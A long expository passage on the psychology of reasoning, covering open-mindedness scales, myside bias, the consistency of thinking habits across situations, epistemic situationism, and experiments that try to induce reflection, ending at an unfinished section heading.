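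AOT can predict performance on many tasks even if those tasks have little in common. Two tasks that each correlate .3 with AOT, and have no other connection, will correlate only .3 × .3 = .09 with each other. So the results from the 20-subtest battery can be explained without a general trait of rationality, but they do mean that success on one task is poor evidence of success on another. In Jackson and colleagues' study, ability, confidence and thresholds together explained 56% of the variance in CRT scores but only 5% of the variance in resistance to framing.

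These three predictors also accounted for everything the tasks had in common. Burgoyne and colleagues controlled only for ability, and their tasks still had something in common. Confidence and thresholds might therefore explain part of what remained. However, the two studies used different tasks, and the Sydney tasks had less in common to begin with.

### What self-report adds and hides

AOT correlates most strongly with superstition and belief in conspiracy theories, which researchers also measure with questionnaires. People who tend to agree with statements regardless of content, or who want to seem sensible, may answer both questionnaires in ways that strengthen these correlations. AOT items that ask about "beliefs" can also strengthen the correlations. Correlations with problem-solving are better evidence because a tendency to agree does not help a respondent solve a probability problem.

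Self-report can also make dispositions look less important than they are. People like Carla, who endorse open-mindedness without practicing it, weaken the correlation between AOT scores and performance. The CRT doesn't rely on self-report, which Toplak and colleagues think is one reason it predicts so well. But solving its problems takes ability, so CRT scores may predict performance partly because they measure ability.

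Controlling for ability can also remove part of a disposition's contribution if, as Baron warns, intelligence scores partly reflect patience. The study will tend to overstate that contribution if the ability test misses some ability, and to understate it if the test also measures some of the disposition. Both errors can occur in the same study, and a more reliable test corrects only the first.

### Dispositions that depend on ability

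Most of these analyses assume that a disposition improves everyone's performance by the same amount. This is doubtful, because a willingness to reflect should help someone who knows the conjunction rule more than someone who doesn't. Klaczynski tested a version of this idea. He expected numeracy to help people solve probability problems only if they had both the ability and the disposition to use it.

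The table converts his estimates into percentage points. Each cell shows how much the share of correct answers rises when numeracy rises by one standard deviation. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Disposition score | Low ability | Average ability | High ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
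| Average | 0.4 | 3.2* | 6.0* |
| High | −1.2 | 4.0* | 9.1* |

Numeracy helped most when ability and disposition were both high. Klaczynski concludes that it helps only when both are at least average, but the table supports a weaker claim. The estimate for people with low disposition scores and average ability (2.5) is close to the significant estimate just below it in the table (3.2), so the data are compatible with a modest benefit even for people who are not inclined to reflect.

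The three-way interaction explained 2.1% of the variance in performance (p = .03 in the main test). The two-way interaction between disposition and ability was essentially zero, so the study doesn't show that dispositions generally help able people more. The pattern depends on numeracy, and a single sample of 216 is small for an effect of this kind. If the effect is real, an average such as 3% could combine a larger benefit for people who already have the necessary knowledge and ability with almost none for others.

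### From prediction to cause

Even a perfectly measured partial correlation would not establish that dispositions improve reasoning. Education could raise both, as could knowledge of statistics, which few studies measure separately from numeracy. Performance could also influence disposition, since people who often catch their own mistakes have good reason to agree that first impressions need checking.

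A stronger test would randomly assign people to a program that makes them more open-minded but doesn't teach them probability, then give them problems they already know how to solve. If their performance improved, prior education and new knowledge of the rules would be unlikely explanations. Such a test is possible only if the disposition can change. Stanovich told the John Templeton Foundation that it was "unknown and uninvestigated" how far people could train a general open-minded attitude. He thought AOT might be more like a heritable personality trait, but added that training can affect heritable traits too.

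## Why open-mindedness scales do not predict bias toward one's own side

Scales of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) predict performance on most reasoning tasks, but they generally don't predict who avoids myside bias. Myside bias is the tendency to search for, judge or produce evidence in a way that favors a view one already holds and cares about. The result is odd because Baron and his colleagues have described AOT as a set of dispositions aimed at avoiding this bias. Stanovich and Toplak call the lack of correlation an embarrassment to that view, and concede that it also fits poorly with their own decoupling account.

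### Belief bias and myside bias

Myside bias resembles belief bias, which leads people to accept the invalid argument that roses must be flowers because both need water. Scales of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) do predict who avoids belief bias.

Hardly anyone cares whether roses are flowers, whereas myside bias involves convictions, which are beliefs that people hold with emotional commitment, often for moral reasons. Stanovich and Toplak illustrate the difference with an imaginary planet just like Earth except that its roses are always brown. A visitor would accept this without wanting to argue. But if the inhabitants also thought left-handed people were morally inferior, the visitor would probably object and defend the opposite view.

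Convictions are also harder to check. Anyone can look up whether health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget, but figures cannot settle whether Americans spend too much on it.

### How psychologists measure myside bias

Most measures of this bias compare how people treat the two sides of an issue. In *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task* (2003), Toplak and Stanovich asked 112 undergraduates to write arguments for and against their own position on three issues, including whether students should pay the full cost of their university education. A student who wrote four arguments for their own view and one against it would have a bias score of three.

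Other researchers ask people to rate arguments that someone else has written. A simple model of such a rating is

$$\text{rating} = a + q \times Q + m \times S,$$

where *Q* is the quality of the argument, and *S* is 1 if it supports the rater's side and 0 if it doesn't. Here *a* is the rater's general leniency, *q* is how much quality matters to them, and *m* is the bonus they give to their own side. Only *m* is myside bias. Someone can be hard to please and good at telling strong arguments from weak ones, yet still give their own side a large bonus.

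Researchers can also compare groups. In an experiment by Stanovich and West, some participants read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash. About 78% of them thought the United States should ban it. Other participants read the same thing about the Ford Explorer, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could notice the inconsistency.

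### The null results

Students in Toplak and Stanovich's study gave more arguments for their own side than for the other side, but the size of this bias was unrelated to their scores on actively open-minded thinking (AOT), dogmatism or need for cognition. Macpherson and Stanovich (2007) measured bias both in producing arguments and in evaluating evidence, and compared each with AOT and need for cognition. According to Stanovich and Toplak, none of the four correlations was significant.

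Stanovich and West (2007) studied opinions that suit people's own circumstances. Smokers, for example, were less likely than nonsmokers to acknowledge the dangers of secondhand smoke. Thinking dispositions barely predicted these biases either. Eichmeier and Stenhouse (2019), working in a different laboratory, asked people to rate the strength of an argument they disagreed with. AOT scores differed between the parties but were unrelated to bias in the ratings.

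Researchers disagree about what a 2008 study by Stanovich and West, on arguments about abortion and the drinking age, shows. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* (Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen, 2024) cites it as evidence that aspects of open-mindedness are associated with less bias, while Stanovich and Toplak describe the relations in it as negligible. A weak correlation could explain both descriptions.

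AOT does predict performance on the argument evaluation test that Stanovich and West introduced in 1997. Although it resembles a test of myside bias, they scored people by how closely their ratings followed the quality of the arguments, after statistically removing the influence of their opinions. This score corresponds to *q* in the model above, and a scale can predict *q* without predicting *m*.

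Marin and colleagues' own data fit this explanation. They asked 1,325 Finns to rate 50 fallacious arguments about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power, from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5 (very well justified). One argument was that the world should not use more nuclear power because it is unnatural to split atomic nuclei by force. On average, participants rated fallacious arguments for their own side 2.63 and those for the other side 1.98, a difference of 0.65 points.

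People who scored one standard deviation higher in actively open-minded thinking (AOT) rated own-side fallacies about 0.10 points lower and other-side fallacies about 0.07 points lower, with age, familiarity with argumentation and other thinking measures held constant. Because they were stricter with both sides, the 0.65-point gap between the two ratings was only 0.03 points smaller. The gap was about 0.11 points smaller for each standard deviation of scientific reasoning skill and about 0.09 points smaller for each standard deviation of cognitive reflection.

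Marin and colleagues found less myside bias among people who scored well on a combination of actively open-minded thinking (AOT), reflection, scientific reasoning and low trust in intuition. AOT seems to have contributed little to that result. Its small contribution is more striking because ratings of the other side's fallacies were already low. They had little room to fall, so almost any useful trait should appear to narrow the gap between ratings of the two sides.

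### Polarization over climate change

According to Stanovich and Toplak, Kahan and Corbin (2016) found that liberals and conservatives who scored high on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) disagreed more about climate change than those who scored low. If open-minded people use their skills to defend their side, AOT could increase bias toward one's own side instead of reducing it.

Baron (2017), in *Comment on Kahan and Corbin*, replied that this conclusion contradicts the definition of AOT. He disputed two ways to reconcile them: that the scale might correlate with some other trait that increases polarization, and that AOT might not be a general trait, so that conservatives don't apply it to global warming. He thought it more plausible that a floor effect, a statistical artifact, had produced part of the result.

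A floor effect can make groups diverge even if actively open-minded thinking (AOT) influences them in the same way. Suppose higher AOT multiplies everyone's odds of accepting human-caused warming by four. If 50% of low-scoring liberals accept it, 80% of high-scoring liberals will. If only 5% of low-scoring conservatives accept it, 17% of high-scoring conservatives will. The gap between liberals and conservatives is then 45 percentage points among low scorers and 63 among high scorers, even though higher AOT moves both groups toward the scientific consensus.

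Stenhouse and colleagues (2018) looked for the interaction and did not find it, so the claim that AOT increases polarization has weak support. They did not find that AOT reduced polarization either. Climate opinions are also an indirect measure of myside bias, because two groups can move apart when one of them follows the evidence more closely. To detect bias, researchers need to know how people treated the evidence as well as what they came to believe.

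### Rejecting claims that flatter one's own side

A more recent finding seems to favor AOT. *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* (Dolan, 2026) reports that liberals tended to agree with doubtful claims that appeal to liberals, while people with high AOT scores tended to reject them. The data come from the Stanovich and Toplak survey that included the claim that an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump was staged.

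The survey had nine such claims, and agreement with each correlated positively with liberalism. Agreement correlated negatively with AOT for seven claims, five of them significantly, and the two positive correlations were close to zero. The table gives five examples. Its last column shows the estimated correlation between AOT and agreement among people who are equally liberal, calculated from the published figures with the partial-correlation formula.

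| Claim | Liberalism | AOT | AOT, with liberalism held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women face discrimination in getting a university degree | .49 | .06 | −.14 |
| The founders set up the US so that only whites can truly succeed, even today | .35 | −.07 | −.22 |
| Prestigious universities conspire to keep out minority students | .24 | −.21 | −.33 |
| Most living white Americans descend from slave owners | .23 | −.18 | −.28 |
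| Whites and Asian Americans rig the economy in their own favor | .14 | −.23 | −.30 |

For all nine claims, the last figure would be between −.14 and −.33. So of two equally liberal people, the one with the higher AOT score is probably less likely to accept these claims. Stanovich and Toplak conclude that AOT helps people avoid a "partisan lure", and they attribute this to cognitive decoupling.

This measure differs from those in the earlier studies because participants said whether they agreed with claims instead of weighing evidence or producing arguments. All nine claims also favored the same side. If people with high AOT scores are stricter with every doubtful claim, they will reject these claims along with ghosts and astrology, but they may still be more lenient toward their own side than toward the other. Marin and colleagues observed roughly that pattern. To show that people with high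 AOT scores have less myside bias, a study would also need to include equally doubtful claims that appeal to conservatives, and find that political differences in agreement were smaller among people with high scores.

Stanovich and Toplak left out conservative claims because people with high AOT scores, who tend to be liberal, might reject such claims because of their politics rather than because they are careful. But without those claims, the survey could not show whether AOT reduces myside bias.

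### Strong convictions and unnoticed conflicts

Stanovich and Toplak suggest that convictions may override the disposition to think open-mindedly. People can easily give up the idea that Linda must be a feminist bank teller, but doubting a moral or political commitment can be painful. They cite a study by Fisher and Keil (2014) in which people almost always believed they could give good arguments for their convictions, but could not. If this explanation is right, AOT should predict bias on mild opinions and stop predicting it as commitment grows. The null results don't test this prediction, because most of them concern issues that researchers chose for being divisive.

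Another possibility is that people don't notice any conflict. Many who get the Linda problem wrong seem to sense that something is off, and an open-minded person might act on that feeling. Nothing in the car experiment prompts that feeling, since a ban on a dangerous foreign car seems sensible by itself. But this explanation can't account for all the null results. Toplak and Stanovich asked for arguments on both sides, and Marin and colleagues told people to be objective and consider only the quality of the justifications. AOT still made little or no difference to the bias.

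### A norm with exceptions

Baron's explanation is that people can endorse open-mindedness on a questionnaire, and usually practice it, but fail to do so where they are strongly committed to a view. Carla may not feel that she is making an exception for herself, because after years of reading about nuclear power she thinks she has already considered the evidence.

This explanation fits the studies by Haran and colleagues, in which AOT scores predicted how much information people gathered about football teams and about colored balls, which nobody had convictions about. But the explanation is hard to refute, since one can explain any failure of the scale by saying that people made an exception.

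Measures of behavior might help. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked 600 people in Britain to give three arguments for their own position on veganism, COVID-19 vaccines or Brexit, and three that an opponent might give. Another 600 people rated the arguments. Participants passed if real opponents agreed with their imitations at least as much as with arguments from people who held the view. Many did well, and those who passed were less likely to regard their opponents as ignorant, immoral or irrational.

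The test avoids the problem that few people will describe themselves as closed-minded. But it measures whether people can represent the other side when asked, which is closer to maximal than to typical performance, so Carla might pass easily.

### When favoring one's own side is reasonable

Some of what psychologists count as myside bias may not be an error. Suppose Maya has good reason to be 90% sure that a drug is safe. She knows that 80% of studies are sound and report the truth, while the other 20% are worthless and report safety or harm at random. If a new study reports harm, the chance that it is sound is

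$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 44\%.$$

If the study reports that the drug is safe, the same calculation with 0.9 in place of 0.1 gives 88%. So Maya should trust a study twice as much when it agrees with her, and a perfectly open-minded person in her position would do the same. But a report of harm should still lower her confidence that the drug is safe from 90% to 50%.

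Reasoning like Maya's justifies some partiality in judging studies, but only if the original confidence came from evidence. Stanovich and Toplak point out that people acquire many convictions in childhood, before they can test them. Maya's reasoning also doesn't excuse rating a fallacy higher because it supports one's own side. For example, the argument that nuclear power is bad because splitting nuclei is unnatural is equally weak whether or not nuclear power is a good idea.

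People may also have practical reasons to favor their own side. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *In a Polarized World, an Open Mind Can Hurt Your Reputation* describes experiments by Hussein and Wheeler on how people judge those who listen to opposing views. Democrats would admire a fellow Democrat for listening to another Democrat who disagreed with the party, but think less of her for listening to a Republican with the same opinion. Someone who values their friends more than an accurate view of tax policy may therefore gain by not listening. Their bias would then be instrumentally rational, though still an epistemic failure.

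### Biased beliefs or biased people

People who show strong myside bias on one issue do not tend to show it on others. Someone might be quite fair about euthanasia but very biased about immigration. Some beliefs, however, reliably produce more bias than others. Stanovich and Toplak infer that bias may be less a property of people than of the beliefs they hold.

If people have hardly any general tendency to favor their own side, no questionnaire can predict it, and the null results are less surprising. Suppose that bias scores on any two issues correlate only .10. The average of three issues then has a reliability of just .25, which halves the correlation researchers observe between that average and any other measure. Even if AOT had a true correlation of −.30 with people's general level of bias, researchers would observe about −.15, and a study with 112 students would find it statistically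 significant only about 35% of the time. A single null result is therefore weak evidence against a modest relation, although studies would probably have found a strong one by now.

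## How consistent people's thinking habits are across situations

Someone's bias toward their own side on one issue is a poor guide to their bias on another. If careful thinking were generally that patchy, it would be hard to see what a questionnaire about thinking dispositions could measure. Psychologists have argued about the consistency of behavior for almost a century, mostly with evidence about honesty, punctuality and aggression. People on both sides have often run together three claims:

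- Stability over time means that people who show more of a behavior than others in one kind of situation will also do so in the same kind of situation later.
- Cross-situational consistency means that people who show more of it than others in one situation will also do so in different situations.
- A stable average means that people who show more of it than others over many occasions, taken together, will also do so over many later occasions.

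Irene, an accountant, checks every figure at work but forwards alarming health stories to her family without reading past the headline. If she does both year after year, her behavior is stable over time but not consistent across situations. Her average carefulness is probably stable too, since she deals with about the same mix of figures and health stories most months.

All three claims compare people with one another. If everyone checks twice as many facts at work as at home, the situation has a large effect on behavior, but cross-situational consistency could still be perfect, because the people who check the most at work could also be the ones who check the most at home.

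### Honesty in schoolchildren

In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. Children could copy from an answer key, exaggerate their results in an athletic contest, or keep coins that came with a puzzle. Their honesty was only weakly consistent across situations, with different tests correlating about .23 on average. But cheating was stable over time when the situation was similar. Copying from a key on one test correlated nearly .8 with copying from a key on a similar test six months later.

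Walter Mischel reviewed this and many later studies in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He found that behavior in one situation seldom correlated above .30 with behavior in another, and that personality questionnaires seldom predicted behavior any better. A correlation of .30 explains only 9% of the variance, so Mischel doubted that broad traits were much use for predicting what people do.

The 91% of variation in behavior that traits don't explain includes measurement error and chance as well as the effects of situations, so it doesn't show that situations control behavior, as many readers concluded. When David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several famous experiments on situations into correlations, they got figures of only about .4.

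### Averages over many occasions

Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel that observing someone once is like giving an exam with one question. A single answer is weak evidence of what a student knows, but the total score on many questions can be a good measure. Epstein therefore recommended averaging a person's behavior over many occasions.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. Suppose that a person's score on any occasion has a part that lasts and a part that changes, and that the total variance is 1. If scores on two occasions correlate *r*, the lasting part accounts for *r* of the variance and the changing part for 1 − *r*. Averaging over *n* occasions leaves the lasting part as it was and divides the variance of the changing part by *n*. Two such averages therefore correlate

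$$\frac{r}{r + (1 - r)/n} = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

If the single-occasion correlation is .2 and each average covers 20 occasions, this gives 4/4.8, or about .83. The table also shows how well an average predicts what the person does on one further occasion.

| Occasions in each average | Correlation between two averages | Correlation between an average and one further occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
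| 5 | .56 | .33 |
| 10 | .71 | .38 |
| 20 | .83 | .41 |
| 100 | .96 | .44 |

The last column never exceeds √.2, or about .45. So Mischel was right that traits predict single acts poorly, and Epstein was right that people can still differ reliably in what they usually do.

The formula assumes that the occasions are a fair sample of the behavior being measured. Mischel and Philip Peake (1982) showed why this matters when they recorded 19 kinds of conscientious behavior, such as attending lectures and keeping a tidy room, among 63 students at Carleton College. Averaging repeated observations of the same behavior raised its stability over time from .29 to .65, but raised the correlation between different behaviors only from .08 to .13.

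This is to be expected, because watching a student attend 20 lectures measures lecture attendance more accurately but doesn't show how tidy the student's room is. To measure conscientiousness, researchers have to average over different behaviors as well. According to the formula, an average of 19 behaviors that correlate .13 with one another would correlate .74 with an average of 19 others like them. A trait can therefore have a fairly stable average even if people's behavior is only slightly consistent across situations.

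### If–then profiles and distributions of states

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued in 1995 that some of the variation around a person's average is a stable feature of that person. Irene checks a claim if it concerns money and passes it on without checking if it concerns health. Another person might do the reverse and have the same average. Mischel and Shoda called such a pattern an if–then profile.

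Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright had looked for these profiles among children at a summer camp. They recorded five behaviors, such as whining and verbal aggression, in five situations, such as when another child teased them or an adult praised them. They then compared each child's profiles from different occasions. In *Epistemic Situationism*, the philosopher Alfano reports that the correlations ranged from .19 for friendliness to .47 for verbal aggression. He considers them higher than psychologists often find, but much too low to reliably predict particular acts. He also points out that Mischel and Shoda proposed a framework for building theories of personality, so citing it doesn't establish that people have any particular trait.

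William Fleeson (2001) proposed that a trait is a distribution of momentary states. He asked students to describe their behavior several times a day for about two weeks. A typical student's behavior varied from moment to moment about as much as students differed from one another, yet students' averages from one half of their reports correlated about .9 with their averages from the other half.

Suppose that carefulness on any two occasions correlates .2, that Dora's average is one standard deviation above other people's, and that Ben's is one standard deviation below. If scores follow bell curves and we compare one occasion for each of them, Ben will be the more careful of the two about 24% of the time. If we compare their averages over 20 occasions, Ben's will be higher less than 1% of the time.

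### Repeating the Cognitive Reflection Test

Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) are very stable. Among 3,302 online workers who took its three original problems at least twice, with a median gap of 221 days, first and last scores correlated .81. Almost two-thirds had the same first and last score. Among the 170 with the longest gaps, which averaged almost four years, the correlation was still .69.

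Practice seems to change scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test very little. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2023), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, followed 14,053 online workers who took the test up to 25 times. Scores rose by only 0.024 items per exposure on average, although people spent much less time on later attempts.

These correlations are evidence that scores are stable over time, but not that people think consistently across situations, because the workers did the same puzzles in the same kind of online study. The faster answers also suggest that many people remembered their earlier answers. A person who remembers answering 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem, and still thinks it is right, will get the same score without showing any habit of thought. The CRT also overlaps heavily with tests of mathematics, so some of its stability must come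 from stable mathematical ability.

### Wise reasoning from day to day

Among studies that follow people through different situations in daily life, those closest to actively open-minded thinking (AOT) examine wise reasoning and intellectual humility. *Wisdom in Context* (Grossmann, 2017) describes wise thinking as including awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, consideration of other perspectives, allowance for change and a search for compromise. Intellectual humility, the recognition that one may be wrong, is one part of wise thinking.

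*Wise reasoning in the face of everyday life challenges* (Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen, 2016) is a daily diary study. According to *Wisdom is more of a state than a trait* (Jarrett, 2016), 152 people in Germany, with an average age of 27, received an email on each of nine days asking about a bad experience from the day before. Most described an argument or dispute. Participants reported how they had responded, including whether they had recognized that they couldn't be sure of the consequences and whether they had looked at the event from other people's points of view.

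Some people reasoned more wisely than others on average, but these differences were smaller than the typical person's changes from one situation to another. People reasoned more wisely when others were present than when they were alone. The researchers estimated that measuring someone's general level of wisdom would take at least nine occasions. This fits the Spearman–Brown formula, under which the average of nine occasions has a reliability of .80 if single occasions correlate at about .31.

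When people reasoned more wisely about an event, they tended to react to it better, for example with more forgiveness and more positive emotions. Their average level of wisdom was associated with only a few of these reactions. This suggests that being wise in general helps a person little on days when they don't reason wisely. However, people reported their reasoning and their feelings about each event together, so a minor dispute could have made it easier both to be fair and to feel better.

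Some variation between situations follows a pattern. Grossmann describes experiments in which people thought aloud about a fictional character's difficult problem. Younger adults reasoned more wisely when the character was young, and older adults when the character was old. A test with only young characters would therefore make older adults look less wise than they are.

Zachry, Phan and colleagues (2018), in *Situation-based contingencies underlying wisdom-content manifestations*, followed people's intellectual humility in daily life for 21 days. Each person's humility varied a great deal between situations, and people showed less of it when they were dealing with someone disagreeable. But each person's average correlated strongly with their score on a questionnaire about general intellectual humility.

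### Three disagreements

In *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior*, Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues (2026) measured intellectual humility by asking people about three recent differences of opinion: one of their choice, one where they turned out to be right, and one where they turned out to be wrong. For each, people recalled details such as the time and place, then answered six questions about what they had thought and done, including whether they had listened carefully to the other person and, if so, how much.

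The format came from 30 preliminary interviews in rural Honduras, where villagers had trouble with number scales and found it easier to talk about real events than imaginary ones. The final samples were 357 English-speaking and 236 Spanish-speaking Hispanic adults in the United States, recruited online, and 2,567 adults in 136 Honduran villages, interviewed in person. Rudnev and colleagues discarded about half of the original online participants, mostly for meaningless answers that probably came from bots.

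The table shows how much of the variance in intellectual humility lay between people and how much within them, after correction for measurement error. The last column gives the correlations between pairs of disagreements.

| Sample | Between people | Within people | Correlation across disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, English | 26% | 74% | .25 to .32 |
| US, Spanish | 19% | 81% | .16 to .24 |
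| Honduras | 44% | 56% | .23 to .30 |

Rudnev and colleagues conclude that intellectual humility is "primarily situational." Differences within the same person account for 74–81% of the variance in the American samples and 56% in Honduras, although the paper gives the 74–81% range for every sample. They suggest that face-to-face interviewing or more structured village life could explain the lower Honduran figure.

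People were humblest where they had been wrong and least humble where they had been right, which is evidence that the questions work. But the difference was at most about .33, and if the units are roughly standard deviations, it explains only 1 or 2% of the variance. Most of the variation within people must have come from something else.

Hondurans who tended to recall disagreements with people of higher status, such as a parent or a boss, reported more humility. Women reported slightly less humility than men, but they also recalled more disagreements with people of lower status, such as their children. The gender difference in humility was no longer statistically significant once Rudnev and colleagues accounted for status. An apparent difference in disposition can therefore come from the situations people are in.

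Intellectual humility can still be a disposition despite the 74–81%. By the Spearman–Brown formula, correlations of .16 to .32 between single disagreements imply that people's average humility over 20 disagreements would correlate about .79 to .90 with their average over 20 others. These figures may be somewhat too high, because people described all three disagreements in one interview, and their mood that day could have made their answers more alike.

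The study also compared these reports with a standard questionnaire about general intellectual humility. Among English speakers, average humility across the three disagreements correlated only .28 with questionnaire scores. An average of three occasions is quite unreliable (about .54 if single occasions correlate .28 with each other), and correcting for this raises the correlation to about .38. General questionnaires therefore give some information about how people usually behave in disagreements, but they are a poor substitute for asking about specific ones. Answers about specific disagreements are still self-reports, and the other people involved might have described some of the disagreements differently.

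### The case for epistemic situationism

Philosophers have used evidence that thinking varies with the situation to attack virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge in terms of intellectual virtues. Virtue responsibilists take these virtues to be cultivated character traits, such as open-mindedness and intellectual courage, while virtue reliabilists count faculties such as good eyesight and memory among them.

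Alfano's *Expanding The Situationist Challenge To Responsibilist Virtue Epistemology* (2012) presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Many people know quite a lot.
2. Knowledge is true belief that people acquire and keep by exercising intellectual virtue.
3. Most people don't have the intellectual virtues that responsibilists describe.

If knowledge requires intellectual virtue and most people lack it, most people know very little. The claim that most people lack it is called epistemic situationism. A virtue such as open-mindedness should operate wherever it is relevant, but Alfano cites experiments in which seemingly trivial influences, such as a slightly better mood, affected how people thought. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people often agreed with a unanimous group that was obviously wrong about the length of a line, but they did this much less often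 if even one other person dissented. So most people have at best narrow traits, such as being open-minded in a good mood or intellectually brave when they have an ally, and these are too unimpressive to count as virtues.

Lauren Olin and John Doris extended the challenge to reliabilism in 2014, arguing that perception and memory are also less reliable than virtue epistemologists assume. They think virtue epistemologists must choose between a demanding standard of virtue that few people meet and one that most people meet but that is not much of an ideal.

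Epistemic situationists can accept that traits exist. In *Epistemic Situationism*, a review of a book of essays on the subject, Doris and Amaya (2018) describe situationism, at least in this philosophical debate, as the view that dispositions matter less, and situations more, than one might expect. They say explicitly that it doesn't deny individual differences.

### Replies from virtue epistemologists

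Some philosophers deny that people who lack intellectual virtues must also lack knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* reports Nathan King's point that, on Linda Zagzebski's version of responsibilism, a person need only inquire as a virtuous person would to have knowledge, which someone without the virtue can do on a given occasion. Alfano answers that if people are open-minded only in good moods, it is unclear why they would so often act open-mindedly in other moods.

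Ernest Sosa accepts much of the evidence but compares intellectual virtue to competence at driving. Good drivers do worse in fog and heavy traffic, but nobody concludes that good drivers don't exist. Doris and Amaya think many situationists would agree. They ask whether such a fragile competence deserves the credit that virtue epistemologists give it, since a person may succeed only because of favorable circumstances they know nothing about.

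Duncan Pritchard and John Turri lower the standard for knowledge. Pritchard holds that a modest exercise of ability can be enough in a friendly environment, as when a tourist learns the way by asking a passerby who happens to know the city. Turri requires only that an ability produce true beliefs more often than chance would. Alfano objects that this may let too much count as knowledge. He imagines a student who has no idea which of four exam answers is right. The teacher eliminates two, and the student wrongly believes she can rule out another, which leaves the correct one. She has used some ability and her belief is true, but few people would say she knows the answer.

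In *Thinking Twice about Virtue and Vice*, Axtell (2017) disputes the evidence for the third claim. He argues that situationists generalize too confidently from a selection of studies, and that mental shortcuts are often reliable when they suit the problem. An experiment designed to make a shortcut fail cannot show how often it fails in ordinary life.

Alfano himself raises doubts about the experiments. Studies of conformity and mental shortcuts have generally replicated, though with weaker effects than first reported. Effects of mood have been harder to reproduce, and effects of physical sensations and metaphors on thought have almost never been reproduced. He concludes that it might be prudent to suspend judgment about both responsibilism and the situationist challenge to it. Without the mood experiments, the case that trivial influences disrupt open-mindedness is much weaker. Asch's conformity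 results are more reliable, but the unanimous opinion of several other people is not a trivial influence.

The experiments also don't show how consistently people differ from one another. They mostly compare people's average behavior in different situations, such as facing a unanimous group or having an ally. If facing a unanimous group made everyone equally less willing to disagree, the person who was most willing before would still be the most willing, and a measure of that willingness would predict behavior as well as before. Epistemic situationism could therefore be true without undermining psychologists' evidence about dispositions.

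### What the predictive findings require

For dispositions to predict rational performance, people must differ in their averages and those differences must last, but an open-minded person doesn't have to be open-minded every time. If performance on any two reasoning tasks correlates .2, even a perfect measure of what people usually do would correlate only .45 with performance on one task, but about .91 with the average of 20 tasks. Real questionnaires do much worse, but the same arithmetic helps explain why they can be useful for predicting a total score and almost useless for predicting a single answer.

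A stable average is not enough for some purposes. Alfano points out that certain virtues seem to require nearly perfect consistency, and the same is true of some jobs. An air accident investigator who considers alternative explanations in 19 cases out of 20 has an excellent average but may blame the wrong part for a crash in the remaining case.

An average also depends on which situations it covers. If Irene moves from accounting to a health charity, she will meet fewer figures and more of the health stories she tends to share without reading. Her average will fall even if her if–then profile stays the same. Her new employer would learn more from seeing how she handles a few health stories than from her average over everything she reads.

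## Making people reflect through instructions, incentives and training

If Irene's carefulness depends on her situation, others may be able to increase it by changing the situation. Psychologists have tried to make people more reflective with delays, instructions, money, images and training. When one of these methods improves someone's reasoning, it may have produced a momentary change, a learned skill or a lasting disposition.

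Suppose Irene's phone shows the prompt "Have you read this?" whenever she is about to forward an article. If she checks more stories only while the prompt is on, its effect is momentary. A course on medical statistics might teach her a skill, such as looking for a control group, that she can later use on similar claims. She has a new disposition only if, months later and without reminders, she checks many kinds of claims more often than she used to, including kinds the course never covered.

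### Delays, instructions and money

In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, Isler and Yilmaz (2022) randomly assigned 3,667 people in Britain to 18 conditions. Everyone answered the three original problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a question about an invalid argument involving roses, and a version of the Linda problem.

The table covers most of the methods meant to increase reflection. The average scores are calculated from the published distributions. Effects are differences from the control groups, measured in standard deviations, and asterisks mark statistically significant ones.

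| What people did | Average score (out of 5) | Effect on score | Effect on self-rated reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or an unrelated writing task (control groups) | 2.24 | | |
| Waited at least 20 seconds before each answer | 2.28 | .02 | .09 |
| Wrote about a time when careful reasoning paid off | 2.35 | .06 | −.04 |
| Read an instruction to rely on reason, not emotion | 2.25 | .01 | .93* |
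| Earned £0.20 for each correct answer | 2.53 | .18* | −.02 |
| Explained each answer in writing | 2.55 | .19* | .22* |
| Did three practice problems and saw the answers | 2.75 | .31* | .01 |
| Did the same problems, read explanations and summarized them | 3.17 | .58* | .35* |

Extra time alone did not help. People who had to wait 20 seconds did no better than the control groups, although they typically spent longer on the test (139 seconds) than people who had received the full training (127 seconds). The instruction to rely on reason made people feel much more reflective without improving their answers. Payment and the shorter training improved answers without making people feel much more reflective, so a researcher who relied on self-reports would have picked the wrong method.

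The training covered three errors, including neglect of base rates, but not the conjunction rule or the arithmetic in the CRT. It probably helped mainly by warning people that such questions contain traps. After the training, each question also came with the words "Pause and reconsider your initial answer," which may explain some of the improvement. Everyone took the test immediately after the training, so the experiment is evidence only of a short-term change.

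The evidence on written explanations is mixed. Isler and Yilmaz cite an earlier experiment of theirs that found a larger benefit (.47), but also studies by others in which explaining a decision had no effect or made it worse.

Hurrying people had a clearer effect than slowing them down. A limit of five seconds per question lowered scores by .46 standard deviations, even though most answers came after the limit. Many experiments compare hurried people with people who have to take their time, and have no control group. The difference can then look like a benefit of reflection when it arose because hurrying lowered scores.

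Comparisons between instructions have a similar problem. Glöckner and Jekel describe an experiment with choices like those between two stocks, in which people told to deliberate chose more rationally than people told to decide intuitively. We cannot tell from that comparison alone whether deliberating improved people's choices or deciding intuitively on command made them worse.

### Considering the opposite and answering to others

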